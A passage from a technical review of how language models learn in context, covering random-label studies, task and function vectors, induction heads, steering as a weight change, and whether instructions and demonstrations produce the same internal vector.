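where the sum runs over the concepts. The pairs Japan–Tokyo, Chile–Santiago and France–Paris fit both "capital" and "largest city". For Egypt this doesn't matter, because both give Cairo. Turkey–Ankara would distinguish them, since Turkey's largest city is Istanbul. If the concepts were equally likely before, and "Ankara" had a probability of 0.9 under the first and 0.05 under the second, the probability of "capital" would rise to about 95%.

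Xie and colleagues tested the idea on GINC, a small artificial dataset of coherent documents. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, learned in context after training on it. Dai and colleagues' argument requires attention layers, which LSTMs lack, so it can't explain in-context learning in general. Models trained on GINC also showed some odd behaviour seen in large models, including sensitivity to the order of examples and cases where prompts without instructions worked better with no examples than with several.

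Choosing among known tasks should be quick. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a later bound of log(N)/τ on the error in a model of this kind, where N is the number of components and τ is the length of the context. Increasing N from a thousand to a million would only double the context needed for the same bound.

Real language models don't quite behave like ideal Bayesian reasoners, however. If the order of observations carries no information, such a reasoner's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after the next observation. For example, someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads, and would move to 66% after seeing heads, must move to 51% after seeing tails. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate this requirement, called the martingale property. Reordering demonstrations can also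 change a model's predictions, which is a problem for a Bayesian account that treats demonstrations as interchangeable.

The best-known evidence for recognition comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones, so a positive film review might be labelled negative. Accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell. It depended more on whether the prompt showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format. When a model wasn't given the possible labels, even random English words in their place worked much better than no labels.

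This is difficult to explain with the gradient-descent account. With labels of +1 and −1, one gradient step from zero predicts η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x) for a new input x. If the labels are random, the positive and negative terms cancel on average, and the prediction carries no information about the correct label for x. But a model that only uses the examples to identify the task as sentiment classification can ignore their labels and rely on what it learned about reviews in pretraining.

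### Tasks where the examples matter

Film reviews make the task easy to recognize, because the words "positive" and "negative" almost name it. In *Learning vs Retrieval*, Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2025) used tasks with numerical outputs instead. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 70B to estimate used-car prices, insurance costs and students' chances of admission to graduate school from up to three features, with up to 100 examples in the prompt. They compared prompts with the real feature names, prompts with generic names such as "Feature 1", and prompts with real names but random outputs.

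Random outputs consistently gave the worst estimates, and did the most harm with 100 examples. Min and colleagues had found the opposite for classification. This result means the models were using the outputs. The models did better with examples whose features were anonymous than with real names and no examples, so they could learn from the numbers alone. Real names together with correct examples were better still. When Nafar and colleagues replaced the names with unrelated ones, such as "Married" for whether a person smokes, this advantage disappeared.

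Recognition and learning therefore both contribute, and how much each contributes depends on the prompt. Nafar and colleagues place them at two ends of a spectrum. Their results don't identify the learning procedure, since least squares, gradient descent and even averaging similar examples would all perform worse with random outputs.

In some newer models, demonstrations also do more than identify a familiar task. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), 16 demonstrations sharply raised the probability that Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 4 31B assigned to the correct colour or count in images that contradicted associations they had learned in training. The probability hardly changed for ordinary images. However, these models could already name colours and count, so the demonstrations may have taught them only to rely on the image.

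### Does in-context learning count as learning?

De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, starts from a formal definition based on the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Suppose that some unknown rule labels every input, and a learner sees examples drawn from a distribution P. It has learned the rule if, on a test set E drawn from any other distribution Q over the same inputs,

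Pr[ error on E ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

where ε and δ are both less than a half. The definition puts no limits on how the learner works. A frozen model together with the examples in its prompt is a function from inputs to labels, like any trained classifier, so it can qualify as a learner without changing its weights.

The argument shows that in-context learning is the kind of process that can satisfy the definition, but experiments are needed to determine whether it does so for a given task. The requirement is also stricter than in the usual form of PAC learning, where training and test examples come from the same distribution, so a model that fails only when the distribution changes would still count as having learned.

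De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine tasks, with up to 100 demonstrations and 1.89 million predictions per model. The tasks used artificial strings as far as possible, so that the models had to rely on the prompt. In one task, the model had to decide whether a binary string had an even number of zeros. De Wynter also made 5% of the labels wrong, so a model that had learned the rule could score at most 95%.

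The best average accuracy was 94% for finding a fixed pattern in a string and 80% for the zeros task, but only 61% for checking whether one string was the reverse of another. Accuracy usually peaked at 50 to 100 demonstrations. We would expect fewer demonstrations to be enough if the models had only needed to recognise a known task. But de Wynter counted badly formatted answers as wrong, so some of the improvement came from learning the answer format.

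Replacing the instruction with random words made little difference once there were enough demonstrations. Shuffling the demonstrations also had only a small effect on accuracy. This seems to conflict with Shen and colleagues' results, but they used eight demonstrations and measured probabilities, which can change a good deal without changing the chosen answer.

De Wynter tested for brittleness by making the test inputs less and less like the demonstrations, for instance by changing the size of a maze. Accuracy fell for every model. With chain-of-thought prompts, which have the model write out intermediate steps, the decline was about three and a half times as steep as with plain demonstrations. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one, because models pick up statistical regularities of the prompt instead of the underlying rule. The data don't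 fully support that conclusion for plain demonstrations, where the average decline was small. Even for chain-of-thought prompts, the decline varied so much that its standard deviation was larger than its average.

The study left out reasoning models, which produce a long series of steps before they answer. De Wynter expects them to do better but to remain brittle. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) covers newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen3.5 9B and gpt-oss-20b, and compares runs with and without reasoning. With reasoning turned off, Opus 4.6 still wrote intermediate steps in 64 of 7,800 replies, though excluding those replies hardly changed the results. Because each written step becomes part of the context for the next token, a theory of how a model reads demonstrations in a single pass can explain only part of how a reasoning model reaches its answer.

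## Demonstrations compressed into a single vector

If a model identifies its task from demonstrations, some of its activations must carry information about the task to the position where the model predicts the answer. In 2023, two research groups independently found that a single vector can carry much of this information.

Both groups used the same kind of intervention. A researcher runs the model on a prompt with demonstrations, such as Japan–Tokyo and Chile–Santiago, and records some of the activations as a vector. The researcher then starts a fresh run with only "Egypt" in the prompt, so the cache contains no keys or values from the demonstrations. The researcher inserts the vector into the residual stream at the last position of a chosen layer and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the model now answers "Cairo", the vector has had the same effect as the demonstrations.

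### Task vectors and the dummy query

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", for which the right answer is "Yellow". They recorded the hidden state (the residual stream after a given layer) at the last arrow. Because the model has processed "Corn" by then, this state might contain the answer as well as the task. To prevent this, they replaced "Corn" with a dummy query, "Plum", when recording the state, then inserted that state into a run on "Corn →". Plums aren't yellow, so there is no reason for the recorded state to contain the answer for corn.

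In their description, in-context learning splits into two functions. With S for the demonstrations and x for the query, the model's output is

T([S, x]) = f(x; θ)  where θ = A(S)

The earlier layers, A, turn the demonstrations into a task vector θ, and the later layers, f, apply it to the query. The same θ is used for every query, which meets the first criterion for a rule that acts like a weight. To test whether θ represents the task and not the particular examples, 50 vectors were computed for each task from different demonstrations and dummy queries. The vectors formed a separate cluster for each task.

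They tested 18 simple tasks with one-token answers on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights. For each model they chose the layer that worked best on a separate set of questions, which was always an intermediate one. On average, the vector preserved 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the models had with demonstrations. Without demonstrations or a vector, accuracy was only 10% to 20%. Some of the results for LLaMA 13B show how much this varied by task:

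| Task | Query alone | Query with task vector | Query with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Present to past tense | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| Antonyms | 19% | 74% | 80% |
| French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| Previous letter of the alphabet | 5% | 34% | 50% |

### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first averaged the hidden state at the last token over many antonym prompts, then added the average to runs without demonstrations. At layer 12 of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, this gave the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. A hidden state contains a lot besides the task, so they then looked for the components that carry the task itself. They limited the search to attention heads, because only attention moves information between positions.

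Their method measures how much each head can repair a spoiled prompt:

1. For each task, they average the head's output at the last token over prompts with correct demonstrations. Call this average ā.
2. They shuffle the outputs in the demonstrations, so that Japan might go with Paris, and record the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for the query.
3. They repeat the run on the shuffled prompt with the head's output replaced by ā, and record the probability again.

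The increase from step 2 to step 3 is the head's causal indirect effect:

CIE = P(correct | shuffled prompt, head's output set to ā) − P(correct | shuffled prompt)

If "Cairo" had a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.25 after the replacement, the effect would be 0.15. Todd and colleagues averaged the effect over many prompts and tasks and ranked the heads. In GPT-J they kept the top 10 out of 448, and in the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 they kept 100 out of 5,120. The function vector for a task t is the sum of these heads' average outputs for that task:

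vₜ = Σ ā (over the top heads)

The heads are the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ. In the example prompts, they attended mostly to the answers in the demonstrations, which would be Tokyo, Santiago and Paris in the capitals prompt.

Todd and colleagues added each vector about a third of the way up the model. Averaged over six tasks, including capitals, antonyms and translation into French, accuracy changed as follows:

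| Model | Query alone | Query alone, with vector | Shuffled demonstrations | Shuffled demonstrations, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These scores count only queries that the model gets right with ten correct demonstrations. With the vector alone, GPT-J answered a little over half of these queries correctly on average, but accuracy ranged from 83.2% on capitals to 19.7% on the past tense. The vector worked much better with shuffled demonstrations than with none, probably because a shuffled prompt still shows the format and the kind of answer to expect. The vector therefore seems to lack some of what demonstrations contribute.

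The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt 'The word "x", means', with a real word in place of x, GPT-J produced the antonym within five tokens 1.5% of the time. Adding the antonym vector raised this to 55.2%. After "When you think of Netherlands," the model normally continued with tulips, windmills and cheese, but adding the capitals vector made it produce "Amsterdam". The vector for translating single words into French sometimes made the model translate the rest of the sentence too, so it encoded more than the task in the demonstrations.

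### A trigger for a procedure in the weights

According to Todd and colleagues, a function vector triggers a procedure in the model rather than performing the task itself. Antonyms are a counterexample to the simplest alternative, which is that the vector works by word arithmetic, as when adding a fixed offset to the vector for a country gives the vector for its capital. If adding v to "big" gave "small" and adding v to "small" gave "big", 2v would have to be zero. Yet the antonym vector, which isn't zero, gave correct answers for 48.2% of words.

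Todd and colleagues tested whether the vector works just by making certain words more likely. When they converted the capitals vector into word probabilities, the top words were capitals, such as Moscow, Bangkok and Paris. They then constructed other vectors that favoured the same words as the originals. For antonyms, a vector that matched the top 100 words had an accuracy of 4.8%. For capitals, even a vector that matched the probabilities of the whole vocabulary reached only 29.0%, against 83.2% for the original.

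They also found that function vectors have almost no effect when added in the last layers. A vector that directly made the right answer more likely should work there too, so they concluded that function vectors depend on nonlinear computations in the middle layers. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to train a vector for each task instead of extracting one from a prompt. Inserted at the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, their vectors averaged 83.5% over seven tasks, compared with 37.3% for function vectors at that layer. The trained vectors still had some effect in late layers, so the earlier argument now looks weaker, since function vectors may fail there partly because of how they were extracted.

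Yang, Cho and colleagues also traced how the fixed weights use a vector. Attention heads in later layers multiply the vector by their value and output matrices, and the sum of these products reproduced much of its effect. Switching off the 10% of heads that relied most on the vector did far more damage than switching off random heads. In a sentiment task, a single matrix described almost everything the later layers did to the vector. Vectors for early layers decoded to words unrelated to the task, but after the rotation contained in that matrix, they decoded to related words.

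This linear effect is still compatible with the idea of a trigger. In the linear description, the vector shifts the final hidden state by the same amount for every review. A vector reconstructed to raise both "positive" and "negative" worked about as well as the original at most layers. The choice between the two labels must then come from how the model processes the review.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested whether a vector works only when the answer can already be read from the model's hidden states. The study covered twelve tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers, on runs without demonstrations. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, a vector could make the model do the task even though the lens found almost no correct answers at any layer.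 On the task of naming capitals, the gap was largest in Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy with a vector reached 88% but the correct answer was among the lens's top ten tokens for only 5.6% of countries.

A small nonlinear network trained to read the hidden states recovered some of the answers in five of these ten cases, including that one. Nadaf found no working decoder for the other five, but the information may still have been present. The comparison also favours the vectors somewhat, because steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in a few generated tokens, while the lens looked only for the answer's first token at the current position. If a model was about to write "the city of Cairo", steering could count as successful while the lens missed the answer.

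Nadaf's results also support the idea that the vector is a trigger. Across tasks, vectors worked best where the model already did fairly well without demonstrations, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect existing abilities rather than teach new ones.

### Induction heads and the effect of removal

Inserting a vector shows that it can make a model perform a task, but the model might perform the task another way when it reads an ordinary prompt. To test the second criterion, that the behaviour depends on the change, we also need to disable the heads that carry function vectors and see how well the model still does the task.

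*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) presented a different kind of head, the induction head, as the main source of in-context learning. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. If a text has mentioned Addis Ababa and "Addis" comes up again, the head attends to "Ababa" and makes it more likely as the next token. Plain copying can't explain the capitals task, however, because "Cairo" doesn't appear in the prompt.

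Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. To find induction heads, they fed each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. A head's induction score is the share of attention that each token in the second copy gives to the token that followed its match in the first. They identified function-vector heads by Todd and colleagues' method and compared the top 2% of each kind. In seven models no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. Still, function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads.

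Because of this correlation, some heads with high induction scores also carry function vectors, so removing heads by induction score alone can be misleading. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. They replaced each removed head's output with its average over many tasks, which erases what is specific to the current prompt, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations per prompt.

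Removing function-vector heads caused a large drop in accuracy. In models with more than a billion weights, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. The gap between the effects of removing function-vector heads and induction heads grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds mattered about equally.

The earlier conclusion about induction heads came largely from a different measure, which compares the loss on the 50th token of a text with the loss on the 500th. This shows how much a long context helps prediction in general. In most of the larger models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did. Oddly, removing most other heads in the 2022 paper seemed to increase in-context learning by this measure, apparently because damage to ordinary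 prediction left more tokens for the context to help with.

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but no heads changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning to copy may help a model develop the more abstract mechanism.

Their comparison slightly favours function-vector heads, because they selected those heads for their effect on answers to prompts with demonstrations, but selected induction heads for their behaviour on random tokens. However, they tested the heads on different tasks from the ones used to select them, so the function-vector heads must matter for demonstrations in general. Because the same heads serve many tasks, removing them is more like disabling a model's ability to use demonstrations than deleting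 its rule about capitals, which limits what the result shows about any one rule.

To test a single rule, researchers can leave the demonstrations in place and insert the vector for a conflicting task. Hendel and colleagues did this with three pairs of tasks:

| Task in the demonstrations | Accuracy on it before the insertion | Task of the inserted vector | Accuracy on it after the insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
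| Next letter | 92% | Change to upper case | 77% |
| Last item of a list | 95% | First item of a list | 78% |
| Past tense | 96% | "-ing" form | 95% |

The models mostly followed the vector, even though they could still attend to demonstrations of the other task. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports a similar test on a small transformer trained on Markov chains. When the inserted vector conflicted with the rest of the context, the later layers took the transition probabilities from the vector alone.

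For simple tasks, then, demonstrations meet the second criterion fairly well. Changing the vector changes which rule the model applies, and removing the heads that carry it seriously impairs performance. The evidence is incomplete because extracted vectors often recover only part of a model's accuracy. The rest may depend on information in other heads or at other positions.

### What one vector cannot express

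Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an inserted task vector acts like a single demonstration, formed as a weighted mixture of the real ones. In the linear-attention models that they analyse, the hidden state at the arrow contains a mixture of the inputs and the same mixture of the outputs:

x* = Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ  y* = Σᵢ βᵢyᵢ

If the rule is linear, the mixture is also a correct example. For instance, averaging (1, 2) and (2, 4) gives (1.5, 3), where the output is still twice the input. With only the mixture in the context, a gradient step from zero gives a matrix proportional to y*x*ᵀ, which has rank one.

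A rank-one matrix can swap two vectors only if they are identical or exact opposites. Suppose W turns x into y and y into x. Every output of a rank-one matrix is a multiple of the same vector, so y must equal c times x for some number c. Applying W twice multiplies x by c² and must give x back, so c is 1 or −1.

Dong and colleagues therefore tested tasks that run in both directions, such as turning "a" into "A" but "B" into "b". With ten demonstrations, Llama 7B swapped the case correctly every time. With a task vector, its accuracy was 91% when all the letters were lower case and 99% when all were upper case, but only 55% when they were mixed. It usually produced the right letter but often in the wrong case. A single example such as "a → A" would be similarly ambiguous, because it fits both "change to upper case" and "swap the case". On a mixture of "go → going" and "going → go", accuracy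 was 80% with demonstrations and 41% with a vector.

The vector did much better at copying letters (98%) and giving antonyms (73%, compared with 83% for demonstrations). Dong and colleagues treat these as the two special cases, with identical vectors for copying and opposite vectors for antonyms. But antonyms also fit the view of the vector as a trigger, since "give the opposite" is the same familiar task in both directions.

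The theory can't be literally true of language models. A rank-one matrix sends Egypt and Peru to multiples of the same vector, so it couldn't produce a different capital for each country, but real models do this with a task vector in place. The fixed weights must supply most of the mapping. The failure on two-way tasks is still an important limit on what a vector can convey, whatever its explanation. With four demonstrations in the prompt, Llama 13B's average accuracy on these tasks rose slightly, from 67.2% without vectors to 70.4% with one vector and 72.5% with one at each arrow.

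A model can also learn in context without forming a usable task vector. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic tasks, including linear regression. In a three-layer model, predictions from a vector had a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for guessing. The vector worked only if each output came directly after its input in the training prompts, with no arrow between them. In deeper models, the task information tended to spread over several layers. In eight-layer models, a single vector did hardly better than chance, although the models could still learn from demonstrations.

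They could make a vector form by adding a training loss term that penalised wrong predictions from the vector alone. The resulting models did about as well as before on ordinary prompts and better on some unfamiliar ones. Compression into one vector therefore depends on the architecture and the training, and it may not happen for every task a language model can learn from its prompt. Hendel and colleagues warn that harder tasks may need more than one vector.

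### Adding a vector and changing a weight

The effect of an inserted vector can be written as a change of weights. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, describe both kinds of intervention on a layer with input h in one formula:

output = (W + ΔW)h + (b + Δb)

Fine-tuning can change both the matrix W and the bias b, though LoRA normally changes only W. Adding a fixed vector amounts to changing only b, much as part of a context's effect becomes a change to a bias in Dherin and colleagues' theorem. A developer who added the capitals vector in every run would in effect be editing a weight, and the edit would remain without the prompt. Ordinarily, the model doesn't store the vector but recomputes it from the demonstrations in each run, so removing them also removes the vector.

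The effect of ΔW also depends on the query, while the effect of Δb on the output does not. If h is a single number, a ΔW of 1 adds 3 to the output when h is 3 and 5 when h is 5, while a Δb of 3 adds 3 in both cases. A fixed vector can still affect queries differently further on, because later layers apply fixed weights and a nonlinearity to the sum of the vector and each query's activations. Suppose a unit in an MLP receives −1 for Egypt and −3 for Peru. ReLU turns both into 0. If a vector adds 2 to each, the unit outputs 1 for Egypt and still 0 for Peru.

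An added vector can approximate a change to W more closely if it varies with the input. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) train small modules that compute a separate vector to add to each hidden state. They show that, for small changes, shifting an MLP's input has an effect of the same form as changing its input matrices. Changing its output matrix adds another term, which requires a shift after the MLP to match. On average, the modules came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning with 0.04% as many trained parameters.

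Some differences remain even then. A block outputs x + F(x), where x comes through the skip connection and F(x) from the MLP. Fine-tuning the MLP's output matrix can change this to x + 2F(x). A linear module placed after the block receives only the sum, so it generally can't double F(x) without also changing x.

A task vector taken from demonstrations is more limited than these modules because it adds the same numbers for every query. A LoRA module trained on capitals can add different vectors for Egypt and Peru, although later weights still have to process its output. The capitals vector is the same for both countries, so the model's existing weights have to produce Cairo for one and Lima for the other.

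## Whether a stated rule and a demonstrated rule produce the same vector

A LoRA module trained on capitals applies the same weight update to every input, however the user words or lays out the prompt. If a prompt implements a rule in the same way, the instruction "Map a country to its capital city" should have the same internal effect as the pairs Japan–Tokyo and Chile–Santiago. Rewording the instruction or turning the examples into a multiple-choice quiz should not change that effect. If every version of the prompt has a different internal effect, it is less clear what "the rule" in the model refers to.

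### Vectors from instructions

Davidson and colleagues extracted function vectors from instructions and compared them with vectors from demonstrations. Todd and colleagues' method relies on prompts with shuffled answers, but an instruction has no answers to shuffle. Davidson and colleagues therefore replaced the instruction with text that conveys nothing about the task, of three kinds:

- random tokens that the model finds about as probable as those of the instruction
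- a piece of a Wikipedia article with about the same length and probability
- an instruction for some other task, such as "English to German dictionary lookup"

Davidson and colleagues used a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, to write the real instructions, some short and some long, and kept the five that worked best for each task. They averaged each head's effect over both lengths and all three replacements and built the vectors from the top 20 heads.

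On 50 datasets, adding the vectors to queries with no instruction raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The instruction-tuned Llama models scored 83% to 85% with the instructions in the prompt, so the vectors reproduced only part of the instructions' effect.

However, the heads were mostly different. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations had 7 in common in the Llama models with 3 billion weights and 4 in those with 8 billion. This is still more than chance, since two random sets of 20 heads would share fewer than one on average. Instructions also seem to rely on more heads, each with a smaller effect.

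Adding both vectors usually gave higher accuracy than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so part of the gain comes from making a larger change to the activations.

Davidson and colleagues also made mixed vectors by choosing the heads with one kind of prompt and recording their outputs with the other. Vectors that used heads chosen with instructions and outputs from demonstrations usually worked better than those that used heads chosen with demonstrations and outputs from instructions. The researchers conclude that the heads for instructions also play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, while the heads for demonstrations are less useful for instructions.

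The effects of individual heads support this asymmetry less clearly. In the instruction-tuned 8B model, the instruction heads raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.0037 on average when the demonstrations were spoiled, and the demonstration heads raised it by 0.0019 when the instruction was missing. But the best heads have larger effects with demonstrations anyway. The instruction heads had 25% of the demonstration heads' effect with demonstrations, while the demonstration heads had 28% of the instruction heads' effect with instructions. The demonstration heads also had the larger relative effect in the other three Llama models. The evidence for the asymmetry therefore comes mainly from the mixed vectors.

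Instruction vectors were much more effective in models with post-training, while demonstration vectors already worked well without it. Post-training makes a model more likely to follow instructions by training it further on instructions paired with good replies and on people's preferences between replies. OLMo 2's developers released a version of the models from each stage. In those models, instruction vectors improved with supervised training on replies and again with training on preferences, but hardly at all with the final stage of reinforcement learning.

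However, post-training did not make instructions and demonstrations share more attention heads. Instruction vectors from post-trained models also worked in several of the original models, but not in the Llama 3.2 ones. Those original models could therefore already use such a vector, though they were worse at producing one from an instruction.

Davidson and colleagues point out that their results can't rule out a common representation that their method misses.

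### The same concept in different layouts

Instructions and demonstrations might produce different vectors because demonstrations have to be generalised and instructions don't. That would not explain differences between vectors that all come from demonstrations. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) used only demonstrations and changed their format. It presented each of seven concepts, including antonyms, plurals and cause and effect, in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. The models were two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with 7 to 72 billion weights.

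For the same concept, function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same question format had an average cosine of 0.90, so their similarity depended far more on format than on concept. The multiple-choice vectors still formed a separate group when the model had to answer with the chosen word instead of a letter, so the letter answers don't fully explain the difference.

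Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads that represent a concept the same way in every format. They compared each head's outputs on all pairs of 1,050 prompts and measured how well the similarities matched a table with 1 for two prompts about the same concept and 0 for any other pair. They call the sum of the best heads' outputs a concept vector. The best heads were in similar layers to the function-vector heads, but in all four models the top five heads of each kind did not overlap.

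To compare the effects of the two kinds of vector, they used prompts that mixed examples of two tasks, such as antonyms and translation into French. After one such prompt, with the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to the start of a French translation and 2% to "sweet". Adding antonym vectors from different formats raised the following tokens most (in percentage points):

| Format of the prompts behind the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
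|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet", so the function vector from French prompts still produced an antonym, but in French. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly produced the bracket that comes before an answer's letter. The concept vector produced the English antonym every time.

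However, concept vectors had almost no effect on queries without demonstrations. They could strengthen a task already in the prompt but not introduce one. Inserting the outputs of individual attention heads from prompts in one format into corrupted prompts in another also identified function-vector heads, but never the top concept heads.

This makes it hard to say which of the two is "the rule" for antonyms. The concept heads represent what all antonym prompts have in common, as a label would, but seem to do little to produce antonyms. The function-vector heads help produce them, but their output also depends on the prompt's language and layout. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may detect the task and pass it on to the function-vector heads, or may be a backup that normally has no role. Their experiments don't show which explanation is correct. They also selected heads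 that represent all seven concepts, so they could have missed a head that represents and produces only antonyms.

### Do perpendicular vectors mean different rules?

Two nearly perpendicular vectors can still share a part that represents the rule. Suppose every function vector is the sum of a format part of length 3 and a concept part of length 1, and all these parts are perpendicular to one another. Two vectors with the same format but different concepts then have a cosine of 9/10, and two with the same concept but different formats have a cosine of 1/10. These are close to the values Opiełka and colleagues found, even though the concept part in the example is identical in every format. They conclude from the low similarity that no linear method could read a format-independent concept from the function vectors. In the example, subtracting the format part would be enough to isolate the concept.

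Some evidence suggests that format has this kind of uniform effect. *From Stories to Features* (2026) computed vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts in several prompt formats. Changing the format moved the vectors in much the same way for all concepts. Ten directions accounted for 71% to 75% of the movement, compared with less than 1% if it had been spread evenly over all directions. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) subtracted the average over all tasks from a model's activations, then looked at how the activations group visual puzzles. In later layers, the puzzles separated less by layout and more by the action the solution required. Neither result concerns function vectors, so it is an open question whether the example describes them.

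Vectors can also be compared by their effects on the model. Nadaf took vectors from demonstrations in one wording and added them to queries in another, using eight wordings for each task. For the capitals task in Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy was 66.5% when the wording stayed the same and 63.2% when it changed. Once the task was known, the cosine between two vectors was almost no help in predicting whether a vector would work with a different wording. Nadaf also cites work that found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors with the same effect on a model's behaviour.

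One weakness of this test is that every wording contained a word such as "capital" or "antonym". The query therefore already named the task, and the vector may only have made the model perform that task.

Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, avoided that problem by using pictures as queries. They took task vectors, which are whole hidden states, from text examples such as "Greece: Athens" and inserted them into runs that contained only an image. In Idefics2, the best of their three models, this gave an average accuracy of 51% on six tasks, compared with 18% when the same text examples were in the prompt and 1% with no examples. Vectors taken from instructions also worked. Luo and colleagues conclude that examples, instructions and images lead to a shared representation of the task.

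This result doesn't necessarily contradict Davidson and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. A hidden state combines the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs, so two prompts could rely on different heads and still produce similar hidden states. A vector from text can also work on an image without matching the vector that image examples would have produced.

In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, Shan (2026) set a harder test by asking whether a change of operation carries over from one kind of input to another. In one case, Shan instructed Qwen2.5-7B to name the number before or after a given number from 0 to 15. Shan then subtracted the hidden state for "after 3" from the one for "before 3" and added the difference to a run where the model had to name the letter after "i". If the difference represents the change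 from "after" to "before", the model should move from "j" towards "h".

Of 36 combinations of wording, input types and operations, only this change, from numbers to letters and back, passed in both rounds of the experiment. It passed when the instructions spelled out the whole procedure, but not when they described only the relation. Shan could not test most of the other 35 because the model did not do the underlying tasks reliably enough, so those combinations are not evidence against transfer.

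Vectors from different prompts can therefore often have the same effect, but the evidence that they are the same vector is weak. If a prompted rule depends on the prompt's layout, that is evidence against its being one abstract operator, but it could still act like a trained weight. Two LoRA modules trained on differently worded questions about capitals would probably also contain different numbers, and each might work best with its own wording.

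### When the vector is present

A weight also applies at every position in a text. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, tested where in a prompt a usable task vector exists. They gave Gemma 3 models prompts of questions and answers marked "Q:" and "A:", recorded the hidden state at each of these formatting tokens, and inserted it at the matching token of a prompt without examples. Only the state at the colon just before the answer reliably made the model do the task. For most tasks, the states at the other tokens had almost no effect.

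Yet a simple linear classifier could identify, almost perfectly, which of 14 tasks the prompt was about from any of the other tokens. The vocabulary of the examples must have helped, but accuracy was still high for tasks that shared a vocabulary. In these models, the task can be identified from almost any token after the first example, but a state that can trigger the task appears only where an answer comes next.

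That is different from a weight, and it suggests that the model rebuilds the vector from the context each time it needs one. The contrast isn't absolute, because states from the colon after "Q" partly worked when Li and colleagues inserted them at the colon before the answer. The place of insertion therefore matters as well as the content. It is also unsurprising that a model has no active rule for capitals where the next token is only a formatting mark.

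Vectors from longer prompts worked better for 12 of the 14 tasks, which shows that a single state can combine evidence from many examples. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. The models got better at counting with more examples, but even with 32 examples, the vector recovered less than half of their accuracy.

When a prompt combined several tasks in one answer, such as giving an antonym and then applying another operation to the next word, the vector at the colon encoded only the first task. Representations of the later tasks appeared at the commas between the parts of the answer, although inserting those alone didn't fully restore the tasks either. No single state contains the whole rule for such prompts. But Li and colleagues inserted only one state at one layer, so a method that covers several layers or positions might recover more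 of it.

### A vector for negation

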